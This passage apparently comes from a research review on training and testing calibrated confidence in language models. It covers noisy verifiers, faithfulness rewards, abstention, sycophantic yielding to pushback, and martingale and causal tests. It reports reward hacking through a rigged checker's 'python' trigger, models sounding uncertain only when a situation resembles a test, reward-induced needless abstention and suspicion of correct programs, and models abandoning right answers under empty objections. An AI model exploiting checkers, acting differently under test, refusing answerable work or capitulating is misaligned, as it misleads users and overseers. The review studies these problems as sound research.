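Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The verifier wrongly rejects a share *g* of right answers and wrongly accepts a share *f* of wrong ones. It can therefore accept the answer either because the answer is right and escapes a false rejection, or because it is wrong and slips through. A reward such as RLCR uses the verifier's verdict in place of the truth, so the model earns most by stating the probability that the verifier will accept:

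*q* = *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *p* at 60%, *g* at 5% and *f* at 20%, this is 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65. The model learns to state 65% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. A developer who measures calibration with the same verifier will find no error, because the verifier accepts 65% of those answers.

The table applies the formula to this example and to two real verifiers, whose error rates on a set of maths problems come from Gupta and Joshi. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge mentioned earlier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

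| True chance of being right | Confidence learned in the example | With the rule-based checker | With the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 9% | 39% |
| 60% | 65% | 54% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% | 85% | 81% |

The rule-based checker makes the model underconfident throughout. The judge makes it overconfident about its weak answers and underconfident about its strong ones. With the judge, an answer that is almost certainly wrong gets a confidence of at least 34%.

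If the error rates are known, a developer can undo the distortion:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

In the example, (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 gives back 0.60. But this works only if the verifier's error rates are the same for every question and don't change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it accepted also rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing them got stronger. A correction based on the earlier rate would leave the model badly overconfident.

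Random errors in the rewards harm calibration more than accuracy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The model could still learn which answers were right because they received higher rewards on average than wrong ones. Calibration depends on the exact averages. With 40% of verdicts reversed, the formula gives 59% confidence for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 42% for one with a 10% chance.

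Checker errors do more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. On simple arithmetic tasks, researchers rigged a checker to accept wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The experiment rewarded only correctness, but if it had included a confidence reward, the model would have received the highest reward for stating 100% confidence in these wrong answers.

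Developers can repair some of this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has a small language model recheck answers that a fast rule-based checker rejected, which gives a running estimate of *g*. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting for that rate raised a test score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's mistakes depended on the format of the answer, but with real verifiers it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over ordinary rule-based rewards. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Occasional access to a trusted checker also helps, but in the experiments with planted triggers, preventing collapse required a trusted verdict at every second training step.

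### Performed doubt

Even with a perfect verifier, a model may learn which kinds of question deserve low confidence without drawing on what it knows about each question. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions about minor poets correctly. If it states 30% confidence in every such answer, it is perfectly calibrated on that topic, but its doubt depends only on the topic, just as the model described earlier wrote "60% sure" whenever it saw an old date.

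A proper scoring rule does reward the model for doing better. Writing 30% every time gives an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A model that wrote 100% for every answer it got right and 0% for every answer it got wrong would have no penalty. But the model has to learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones during training, and the topic is probably an easier cue to learn. The incentive also shrinks as the topic becomes a better predictor of whether an answer is right. If the model is right about only 5% of minor poets, always writing 5% gives an average penalty of just 0.05.

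Confidence was still off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions after RLCR and by 46 points after behaviourally calibrated training. This could be because the models partly learned how cautious to be on the training topics. The results don't establish this, because a model could also estimate its own accuracy poorly in a new subject.

### Rewarding agreement with the model's internal state

One way to address performed doubt is to reward a model for reporting its own state accurately. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the confidence a model writes beside each sentence with how consistently the model makes the same claim across repeated samples. The paper calls a close match faithful calibration. The reward also includes correctness, ordinary calibration and response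 format, so it still uses an answer key.

Their method, RLMF, adds a further step. After writing a response, the model predicts what share of its confidence figures are faithful. Training then gives extra weight to responses that were more faithful than average, in proportion to the accuracy of this prediction:

weight = 1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

If 80% of the figures are faithful, the weight is 1.91 when the model predicts 50% and 2 when it predicts 80%. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no extra weight, so a model can't gain by being unfaithful and accurately predicting a low score.

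The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions about lesser-known facts and tested them on ten sets, including maths and science. In the table, faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score, for which lower is better, compares the consistency of the model's samples with whether its answers were right. It does not use the stated figures.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: Brier score | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: Brier score |
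|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Same reward, no extra weight | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models report their own consistency much more faithfully, putting them ahead of GPT-5, which scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to help. The extra weight also made consistency a better guide to the truth for Qwen but a worse one for Llama, where the Brier score rose from 0.20 to 0.26. Liu and colleagues regard some trade-off between the two kinds of calibration as inherent and leave developers to decide which matters more.

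A model's report of its confidence can be faithful without being calibrated, because a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a model names Tchaikovsky in nine samples out of ten, but is right only half the time when its samples agree that much. A faithful report is 90%, and a calibrated one is 50%. A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. If it is right on 70% of a set of questions and writes 70% beside every answer, its figures match its accuracy, even though some of its answers hardly vary between samples and others vary a lot.

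Faithful confidence reflects how consistently a model gives an answer, so it is also calibrated when that consistency matches accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found this match in base models that answer directly, but many models lose it in later training. Rewarding faithfulness in an overconfident model therefore makes it accurately report confidence that is too high. That would help a researcher looking for firmly held false beliefs, but not a patient who needs to know whether the answer is right.

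### A target between belief and accuracy

CogConf, a confidence target that Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, propose, combines the answer key with the pattern of a model's mistakes. The researchers sample ten answers to each question and group the wrong ones by meaning. If no answer is right, the target is higher when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. If some are right, the target starts from the share of right answers and rises when the others are scattered, since no single wrong answer competes strongly with the right one. With the researchers' default settings, the formula gives these targets:

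| Ten sampled answers | Share right | CogConf target |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 0% | 25% |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| Four right, six identical wrong answers | 40% | 40% |
| Four right, six different wrong answers | 40% | 52% |

The 25% target in the top row is a compromise between how firmly the model holds its answer, which is close to 100%, and its accuracy against the answer key, which is 0%. The training therefore teaches a model that never gets the question right to claim 25% confidence simply because its answers are consistent.

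Despite this, the method calibrated models well. On two familiar question sets, it lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.265 to 0.075, while training towards the plain share of right answers lowered it to 0.102. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.078 with the method and to 0.148 with the plain share. Accuracy hardly changed. A target can therefore be wrong for individual questions and still improve average calibration, at least in these two small models.

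Like the plain-distance penalty described earlier, the reward can also favour writing 100% where 70% would be accurate, because it shrinks as the plain distance between stated confidence and the target grows.

### Questions without a verifier

We have no answer key for whether a lie was justified, which side of a live scientific dispute is right, or what the climate will be like in 2100. The climate forecast can eventually be checked, but far too late to train a model today. Training on questions with known answers might carry over to questions like these, but the large errors on unfamiliar factual questions suggest it may not. We can check without an answer key that a model's confidence in incompatible answers adds up to no more than 100%, but a model can pass that test and still have the wrong confidence in each answer.

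Phan (2026), in *The Confidence Collision*, proposes training models to respond well to disagreement between sources. Ivan Phan is an independent author, and his paper is a design for a training stage that would follow the usual ones. The model would read material that includes prominent misinformation, disputed claims and manipulative framing. A grader would then compare a small random share of its answers, perhaps 1% to 5%, with trusted references kept separate from that material. The reward would depend on what those references show:

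- If they agree, the model earns reward for being accurate and suitably confident.
- If they disagree, it earns reward for noticing the conflict and lowering its confidence accordingly, whichever side it favours.
- If they do not settle the matter, it earns reward for saying so or declining to answer.

This would give developers something to score, but, as with faulty verifiers, the model's confidence would become calibrated to the chosen sources. Agreement is good evidence when historians date an event but weaker evidence when ethicists judge what is right, and forecasters who share an assumption can all be wrong about 2100. Phan acknowledges that someone must choose the sources and decide which topics count as contested, and calls this an unsolved problem of centralised authority. He also warns that an attacker could make a model doubt a settled fact by flooding the web with false claims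 about it. He proposes counting only conflicts among trustworthy sources whose origin the grader can establish.

Phan's main worry is what he calls the verification proxy trap, in which the model learns to sound calibrated without being so. Suppose that studies disagree about how the body processes a drug when the model is trained, and a later study settles the question. A model that learned to attach "this is disputed" to the drug's name will keep doing so even when given the new study. A model might also learn to sound uncertain in situations that resemble a test and confident elsewhere.

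Rare checks make this worse if the rest of the training still rewards a confident tone. Suppose a confident wrong answer earns 0.1 points from the ordinary grader and loses 1 point when a check catches it. With checks on 2% of answers, it earns 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 1, or about 0.08 points on average, so training still rewards overconfidence. The penalty would have to exceed 4.9 points to make the average negative. Phan compares the checks to tax audits, which affect behaviour at similarly low rates, but he notes that taxpayers anticipate audits, while a model in training doesn't anticipate checks. He therefore suggests rewarding calibrated uncertainty throughout training, perhaps with a second model that predicts conflicts between sources. That would add another imperfect grader for the first model to exploit.

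Phan writes that no prototype exists and proposes experiments to test the idea. The design is reasonable to try, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

### Too few errors to learn from

Confidence training needs wrong answers as well as right ones. A model that answers 98% of the training questions correctly makes only 20 errors per 1,000 questions. Its average Brier penalty is 0.0200 if it always claims 100% confidence and 0.0196 if it claims the correct 98%, so the reward hardly distinguishes certainty from honest confidence. The difference becomes large only on harder material. If the model is right half the time, the penalty for claiming 98% is 0.23 higher than for claiming 50%.

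Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, argue that writing harder questions is not a lasting solution. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $120,000 to produce. On Humanity's Last Exam, another expert test, the best models' accuracy rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year.

The researchers instead deliberately make a model worse at easy questions. They use either unlearning, which reverses ordinary training so that the right answers to selected questions become less likely, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They then train a probe to predict from the damaged model's activations whether its answers are right, and attach the probe to the original model. This can work only if the damaged model represents its induced ignorance in much the same way as the original represents real ignorance, so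 they keep the damage small.

They tested this on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The probe was trained on 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions, on which every original model scored above 90%, then tested on answers to much harder science questions. On the hard questions, it was notably better calibrated than a probe trained on the undamaged model, and it did only slightly worse on easy ones. They chose the amount of damage without using any hard questions, by picking the setting that made the probe's confidence vary most.

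The result shows that this kind of training can work even when natural errors are scarce. The method still needs an answer key, because the probe learns from whether the damaged model was right. Hager and colleagues trained an outside probe, so their experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its own confidence this way. They also simulated the shortage with fairly small models.

Deliberately collecting hard questions for training can make a model underconfident. If a model trains only on questions it gets right half the time, it can be well calibrated in training by always stating 50% confidence, but that is far too low for everyday use. This may explain why Guo and colleagues' model was underconfident on trivia.

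### Needless suspicion and abstention

A reward for admitting doubt can also be too generous. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small models to judge whether Python programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct" and get a fixed reward without a check. The danger was that the models would call every program correct. To prevent this, the reward for a valid failing input has to be large enough that looking for one is worthwhile on average.

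When looking for a bug in a faulty program earned twice the fixed reward on average, both models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. When it earned three times as much, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Calling a correct program "buggy" earned nothing, since no input can expose a bug in a correct program. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that each training step on a faulty program also made the answer "buggy" more likely on other programs. A reward that is right for every example can therefore still teach a model to doubt correct programs.

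A similar experiment with grade-school maths, which gave a fixed reward for "I don't know", led to needless abstention. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. After training with a high enough reward for abstaining, it answered at most a fifth of the problems.

Some rewards build in a fixed level of caution. For example, a 1-point penalty for mistakes favors answering only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this ignores how hard each question is, and raises the reward for abstaining to 1 when all the model's attempts fail. The threshold is still 50%, so the change mainly strengthens the incentive to abstain on very hard questions.

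Too little caution seems to be a bigger problem than too much in models that haven't been trained to doubt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. They almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Excessive abstention is therefore mainly a risk of training models to doubt, and a developer can detect it by tracking how many questions the model answered correctly before the training and now declines.

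### Yielding to pushback without evidence

Doubt is also excessive when a model gives up a right answer because a user objects without giving a reason. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, under pushback, a Qwen and a Llama model switched from right answers to wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively, but from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At the Qwen model's rates, pushback on every answer would lower a model's accuracy from 60% to about 40%, and would reduce accuracy for any model that starts above about 23%. *Not One Belief* similarly found that challenges without content turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones.

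Stronger models vary more in how they respond to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversations with and without one line of pushback for eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the user stated the opposite view on arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51.1 points.

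Sonnet usually redid the calculation. Without pushback, 15% of its replies contained visible working. Under most of the polite objections, 70% to 91% did, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku seldom recalculated before giving in, and 98% of its replies without working changed its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also concludes that an objection without information can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason. Such an objection can prompt work that produces evidence about the answer, but it is not evidence itself, so the model's confidence should depend on the result of that work.

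The wording of the objection also matters. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Haiku reacted more strongly to the expression of doubt. Huang and Zhang did not count these changes as errors because the moral questions had no answer key.

None of these studies shows that rewards for calibration or correction cause yielding, but such rewards could easily do so. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its training data include challenges to every wrong answer but to only one right answer in six. Out of 100 answers, 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones are challenged, so a challenged answer is right only 20% of the time. A proper scoring rule will teach the model to lower its confidence to 20% whenever someone objects. If users challenge right and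 wrong answers equally often, its confidence should stay at 60%.

The remedy is to make empty challenges equally common after right and wrong answers, so that giving in brings no reward on average. Phan describes Epistemic Independence Training, which does this with appeals to authority and popular opinion. The training would also need objections that contain evidence, such as the note about Bruch's concerto, because a model trained only on empty ones could learn to ignore every objection.

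## How to test whether the doubt is real

A model can learn to report 30% confidence in every answer about minor poets, or to lower its confidence whenever a user objects, and still do well on a standard calibration test. Detecting these habits requires several tests, because a model can meet some of the conditions for real doubt and fail others.

### Three scores and their blind spots

Tracking is the easiest condition to measure. Suppose a model answers *N* questions and writes a confidence *q* beside each answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers mostly use three scores:

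ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / *N*) × |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

Brier score = sum over answers of (*q* − *y*)² / *N*

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

ECE groups answers with similar confidence. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which compares pairs of one right answer and one wrong one. The table gives the scores of four imaginary models.

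| What the model writes | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half its answers and 30% on the rest, and is right at those rates | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% and 95% on the same two halves | 60% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 95% on everything | 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the first two models, although only the second helps a reader find errors. Out of 100 answers, the second model has 45 right and 5 wrong at 90% confidence, and 15 right and 35 wrong at 30%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. The third model ranks its answers in the same way and gets the same AUROC, even though it assigns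 95% confidence to answers that are right 30% of the time.

The Brier score reflects both faults, but it also depends on how easy the questions are. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into parts:

Brier score = calibration error + accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − separation

Here calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and separation is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The second model's Brier score is therefore 0 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. The fourth model has no separation but has the best Brier score in the table because it is nearly always right. A lower Brier score is therefore evidence of better doubt only if the models are about equally accurate.

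ECE also depends on where the groups begin and end. Suppose a model writes 52% on some answers that are right 58% of the time, and 58% on an equal number that are right 52% of the time. If one group runs from 50% to 60%, the two errors cancel and ECE is zero.

Good results on all three scores can come from a habit, such as writing 90% on every question about capital cities and 30% on every question about poets. Calculating AUROC separately for each topic would expose this, because AUROC would be 0.5 for both topics.

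### The direction and size of a revision

Testing how a model responds to evidence requires questions where the strength of the evidence is known. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to a question with two options, and then consults a reference work that is right 80% of the time on such questions. If the reference disagrees, the odds of being right should fall by a factor of four, which brings confidence down to 37%. If it agrees, the odds should rise by the same factor, which brings confidence up to 90%.

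Log odds are a convenient scale for these changes because dividing the odds by four is the same size step from any starting point. On this scale, a model that falls from 70% to 54% has moved only half as far as it should, while one that falls from 70% to 10% has moved more than twice as far as it should.

With real evidence, nobody knows the correct factor in advance. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, inferred it from outcomes. They gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a probability after each. A measurement withheld from the models settled whether each hypothesis was true.

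The researchers judged the size of the updates by comparing hypotheses that started with similar probabilities. If a model multiplies the odds of some hypotheses by four and leaves others almost unchanged, the odds of being true should be four times as high in the first group as in the second. If the real ratio is smaller, the model's updates were too large.

They also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on this task with a Brier reward and called the result Ibis0. They trained another version with log loss to output a single number instead of text. In the table, calibration error is a smoothed variant of ECE that doesn't require grouping predictions. The last column expresses the researchers' measure of update size in terms of the example just given, so the ideal value is 4.

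| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Change in odds that outcomes justified when the model multiplied them by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 | 1.2 |
| Ibis0 | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 3.4 |
| Ibis0, single-number version | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | Between 1.2 and 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | Between 1.2 and 3.4 |

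The untrained model and the two proprietary models had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. This is partly because the researchers made exactly half the hypotheses true, which the models had no way to know. Telling the models to start from 50% slightly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

The single-number version had the best Brier score and AUROC, yet its updates were much too large. This supports the premise that accurate doubt need not lead to updates of the right size. But Ibis0's updates were close to the right size, although its reward never compared its probabilities before and after a new result. Each training case showed the model between 2 and 16 results, and the reward scored one probability. Practice with different amounts of evidence may have taught the model how much weight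 to give each result.

However, Ibis0 left its probability unchanged after 68% of the results, and the researchers excluded those cases from the measure of update size. The measure shows that Ibis0's updates were about the right size when it made them, but not that it was right to make none in the other cases. Random variation between samples also makes overreaction look worse in the models that write their probabilities as text, so the untrained model's true figure is probably somewhat better than 1.2.

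Igoe and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent. If a supporting result and a refuting result are independent, their combined effect on the log-odds should equal the sum of their separate effects. The untrained model's odds differed from this prediction by an average factor of about 5.7, and Ibis0's by less than 1.3. The order of the results should not matter either, but the single-number version gave extra weight to results presented early.

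How far a model moves is, on its own, weak evidence of whether its doubt is real. After all 16 results, the untrained model had moved further towards the truth than any other model but still had the worst Brier score.

### Better calibration or better knowledge?

To help explain where Ibis0's improvement came from, the researchers rescaled the untrained model's probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes. This cut its calibration error from 0.310 to 0.060 but left its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, almost unchanged. Much of the untrained model's poor calibration was therefore a scaling error that a simple correction can fix, but the correction could not supply the better discrimination that came with training.

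In the second check, Igoe and colleagues trained the single-number version on two of the three biological fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones, because what it had learned about which hypotheses were likely to be true did not carry over to the new field. In every field, half the hypotheses were true, so a model that had merely learned to keep its average estimate near 50% would look better calibrated in all three. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may explain the calibration result.

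### Revisions that are predictable in advance

Another test of revision works without knowing how strong the evidence is. If a model's predictions imply that its confidence will rise on average after it reads a reference work, its confidence should already be higher. Its current confidence should equal the average of its predicted later confidence, which statisticians call the martingale property.

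For the model with 70% confidence, the reference will disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and agree with probability 0.62. The average of its later confidence is:

0.38 × 36.8% + 0.62 × 90.3% = 70%

Suppose the model gives agreement its proper weight but disagreement only half, so that disagreement lowers its confidence only to 54%. Its later confidence then averages about 76%. Anyone who knew this could predict a six-point rise before the model had read anything.

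He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measurement. Across many questions, they fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

The slope *M* is the score. If it is 0.1, the average change in a belief that starts at 80% is 5 points higher than in one that starts at 30%. A positive score means the model tends to move further towards what it already believed.

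The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and conference paper acceptance decisions. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. When one model reasoned alone, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. *M* averaged 0.037 per step on forecasts, 0.086 on acceptance decisions and 0.103 on disputed opinions.

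One prompt encouraged the models to think critically and challenge their first view, so it served as a doubt marker. The average score was 0.072 with this prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, a difference well within the margin of error.

A positive score may mean that the model looked for support for what it already believed, which is how He and colleagues interpret it, or that its first estimate was too cautious. Suppose a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time and at 40% on claims that are true 20% of the time. If reasoning moves it to 80% and 20%, its beliefs have improved, but its score is 2, which is very high. On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which supports the researchers' interpretation. They found no such link for the decisions about papers.

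A score of zero proves little by itself, because a model gets zero if its view never changes or if it changes at random. He et al. also studied only the models' own reasoning, without new outside evidence, so the score can reveal bias in how a model reasons toward a view but not whether a correction would change that view.

### Coherence without correctness

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to two small open models. Each model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with only its own earlier answers added to the context. These answers contain no new information about the world, so the model's probabilities should not drift in any direction on average.

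Llama-3.1-8B's predictions drifted, mainly over the first five answers, and then settled. The researchers reduced the drift by putting a few ordinarily sampled answers into the prompt. They also trained the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which requires no answer key. This reduced the drift further on all three question sets. The table shows how Llama's ECE changed.

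| | TinyMMLU (academic subjects) | AI2-ARC (science) | CSQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five samples in the prompt | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| After training, one sample in the prompt | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| After training, five samples in the prompt | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

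On the common-sense questions, the five samples made the untrained model's beliefs steadier but raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues conclude that sound Bayesian beliefs must pass the martingale test, but that passing it doesn't guarantee calibration.

The results also give modest evidence that training on a signal from the model's own predictions can improve calibration without an answer key, perhaps because pretraining had already made those predictions informative. With five samples in the prompt, the trained model was better calibrated than a single ordinary answer on all three sets, but with one sample it was better on only one set.

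### Evidence compared with insistence

A model that lowers its confidence to 37% after reading a contrary reference has passed one test, but it fails another if it does the same when a user merely repeats "you're wrong". Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose an Evidence Sensitivity Index for this kind of comparison:

index = share of sessions with new evidence in which the model updates − share of sessions with only conversational pressure in which it updates

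A model that updates in 80% of the first kind of session and 20% of the second has an index of 0.6. The index is zero if the model updates equally often in both.

Their benchmark contains 2,400 simulated conversation histories about health, politics, personal values and products, each 10 to 50 sessions long. In some sessions the simulated user meets new evidence, and in others the user faces only conversational pressure towards a different view. Seven older models estimated the user's opinions after each session. When they could consult five earlier sessions, the index was 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.19 for the smallest model, Llama-3 8B.

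These figures measure how well a model follows changes in the user's beliefs, not how it revises its own. The benchmark's separate score for resisting drift is even less useful, because its formula gives a perfect 1 whenever the user's belief has stayed the same, whatever the model predicts.

A researcher can easily adapt the index by continuing the conversation in two ways after the model answers a question, once with evidence and once with insistence alone. Comparing the changes in confidence would be better than counting updates, since the index ignores the direction of each update and treats all changes above its threshold alike. The researcher should also record whether the model reworked the problem after the user insisted.

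### Does internal confidence produce the stated figure?

All these tests examine a model from outside. A model might give suitable confidence figures only because it has learned which phrases go with which questions. Causal tests, which alter something inside the model, can help rule this out.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia questions. The model read a question and its own answer, then rated its confidence. The researchers suspected that it formed a judgement at the line break just after the answer, before the point where it had to state its confidence.

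They found a pattern in the model's activations that distinguished confident answers from doubtful ones. Stated confidence rose when they added the pattern at the line break and fell when they subtracted it there. Making the same change one token later had no effect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, on maths and factual questions, stated confidence rises and falls roughly in proportion to the strength of such a pattern.

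The researchers ran a stricter test by swapping activations between questions. When they copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused no comparable shift, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. The activations also predicted the stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone did.

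These experiments show that the figure depends on an internal evaluation of the answer, but not that the evaluation is accurate, because the added pattern can raise confidence in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

Researchers could test whether a model's confidence is grounded by changing the facts it is trained on while keeping the question's wording the same. For example, they could train it on the birthplaces of half the poets in a set, then ask where each poet in the set was born. If the model's confidence is grounded, it should rise for the poets covered in training and stay low for the rest.

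### Does confidence change what the model does?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects how models act. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the models' confidence. The researchers then gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining.

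Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as the effects of other factors, such as the question's topic and wording. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Directly altering Gemma 3 27B's activations to boost confidence made the model abstain less, and suppressing confidence made it abstain more.

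The researchers found the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was slight. The pattern may therefore have contained some of the inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, which makes the intervention less decisive. A pattern taken from questions that didn't offer abstaining as a fifth option would give a cleaner test.

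The experiment doesn't show whether the written figure affects what a model does, because the researchers collected stated confidence in a separate conversation, and the models could not have read it when they decided whether to abstain. To test this, a researcher could change only the figure in the model's own text, from "90% sure" to "40% sure", and see whether the model becomes more likely to look the answer up. If it doesn't, the figure reports the model's confidence but doesn't influence that decision.

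Igoe and colleagues' results suggest that good confidence estimates don't automatically lead to good choices. When they asked Ibis0 to pick the most useful next experiment, it did no better than the other models. Choices improved only when a program used a trained model's probabilities to calculate how much each experiment should reduce uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice made by prompting alone.

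### A proposed experiment

None of these results isolates the marker from the reward. Ibis0, for example, differs from its untrained counterpart in its practice on biology as well as in its reward for accurate probabilities. The following is a proposed design for separating the two. It would train five versions of one model:

| Version | Doubt marker in the reasoning | What the reward scores |
|---|---|---|
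| Plain | No | Correctness |
| Marker only | Yes | Correctness |
| Calibration only | No | Correctness minus the Brier score |
| Marker and calibration | Yes | Correctness minus the Brier score |
| Shuffled | Yes | Correctness minus a Brier score calculated from shuffled labels |

The marker would be a new token that the model can write while it reasons, with an instruction to use it when unsure. After the final answer, every version would also have to state the probability that the answer is right, because the calibration reward is calculated from that number. Asking for a probability slightly encourages doubt, but all five versions would get the same request. They would also use the same questions and length of training, with at least five runs of each version, because a single run can do well or badly by chance.

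In the shuffled version, the reward for correctness would use the real verdicts, so the model would still learn to answer. The Brier score would use the verdict on a different question from the same topic. The model could therefore learn how often it is right on each topic, but its AUROC within a topic should stay at about 0.5. If a model trained with the real labels does better within topics, it must have learned something about which of its answers are wrong.

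The researchers would train the models on trivia and maths, then test them on medicine, law and questions that invite misconceptions. They would also check whether any test facts appeared in the training material. Igoe and colleagues found such an overlap in their data, although removing it changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005. About 2,000 questions per subject would be enough to measure an AUROC near 0.5 to within roughly 0.03.

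To test how a model revises its confidence, researchers would continue each conversation in several ways. The model might read a reference that is right 80% or 60% of the time, read an irrelevant passage of the same length, or meet a user who insists without evidence. On a question with two options, a model with 70% confidence should fall to 37% when the better reference disagrees and to 61% when the weaker one does. Using two references of different reliability would expose a model that has learned to lower its confidence by a fixed amount at any disagreement.

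| Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|
| Change in log-odds divided by the change that the evidence warrants | 1 for both references |
| Average change in confidence over all the references, whether they agree or disagree | 0 at every starting confidence |
| Change after insistence or irrelevant text | 0, unless the model finds a new reason |
| Use of a look-up that costs points | Only when the model's confidence makes it worth the cost |

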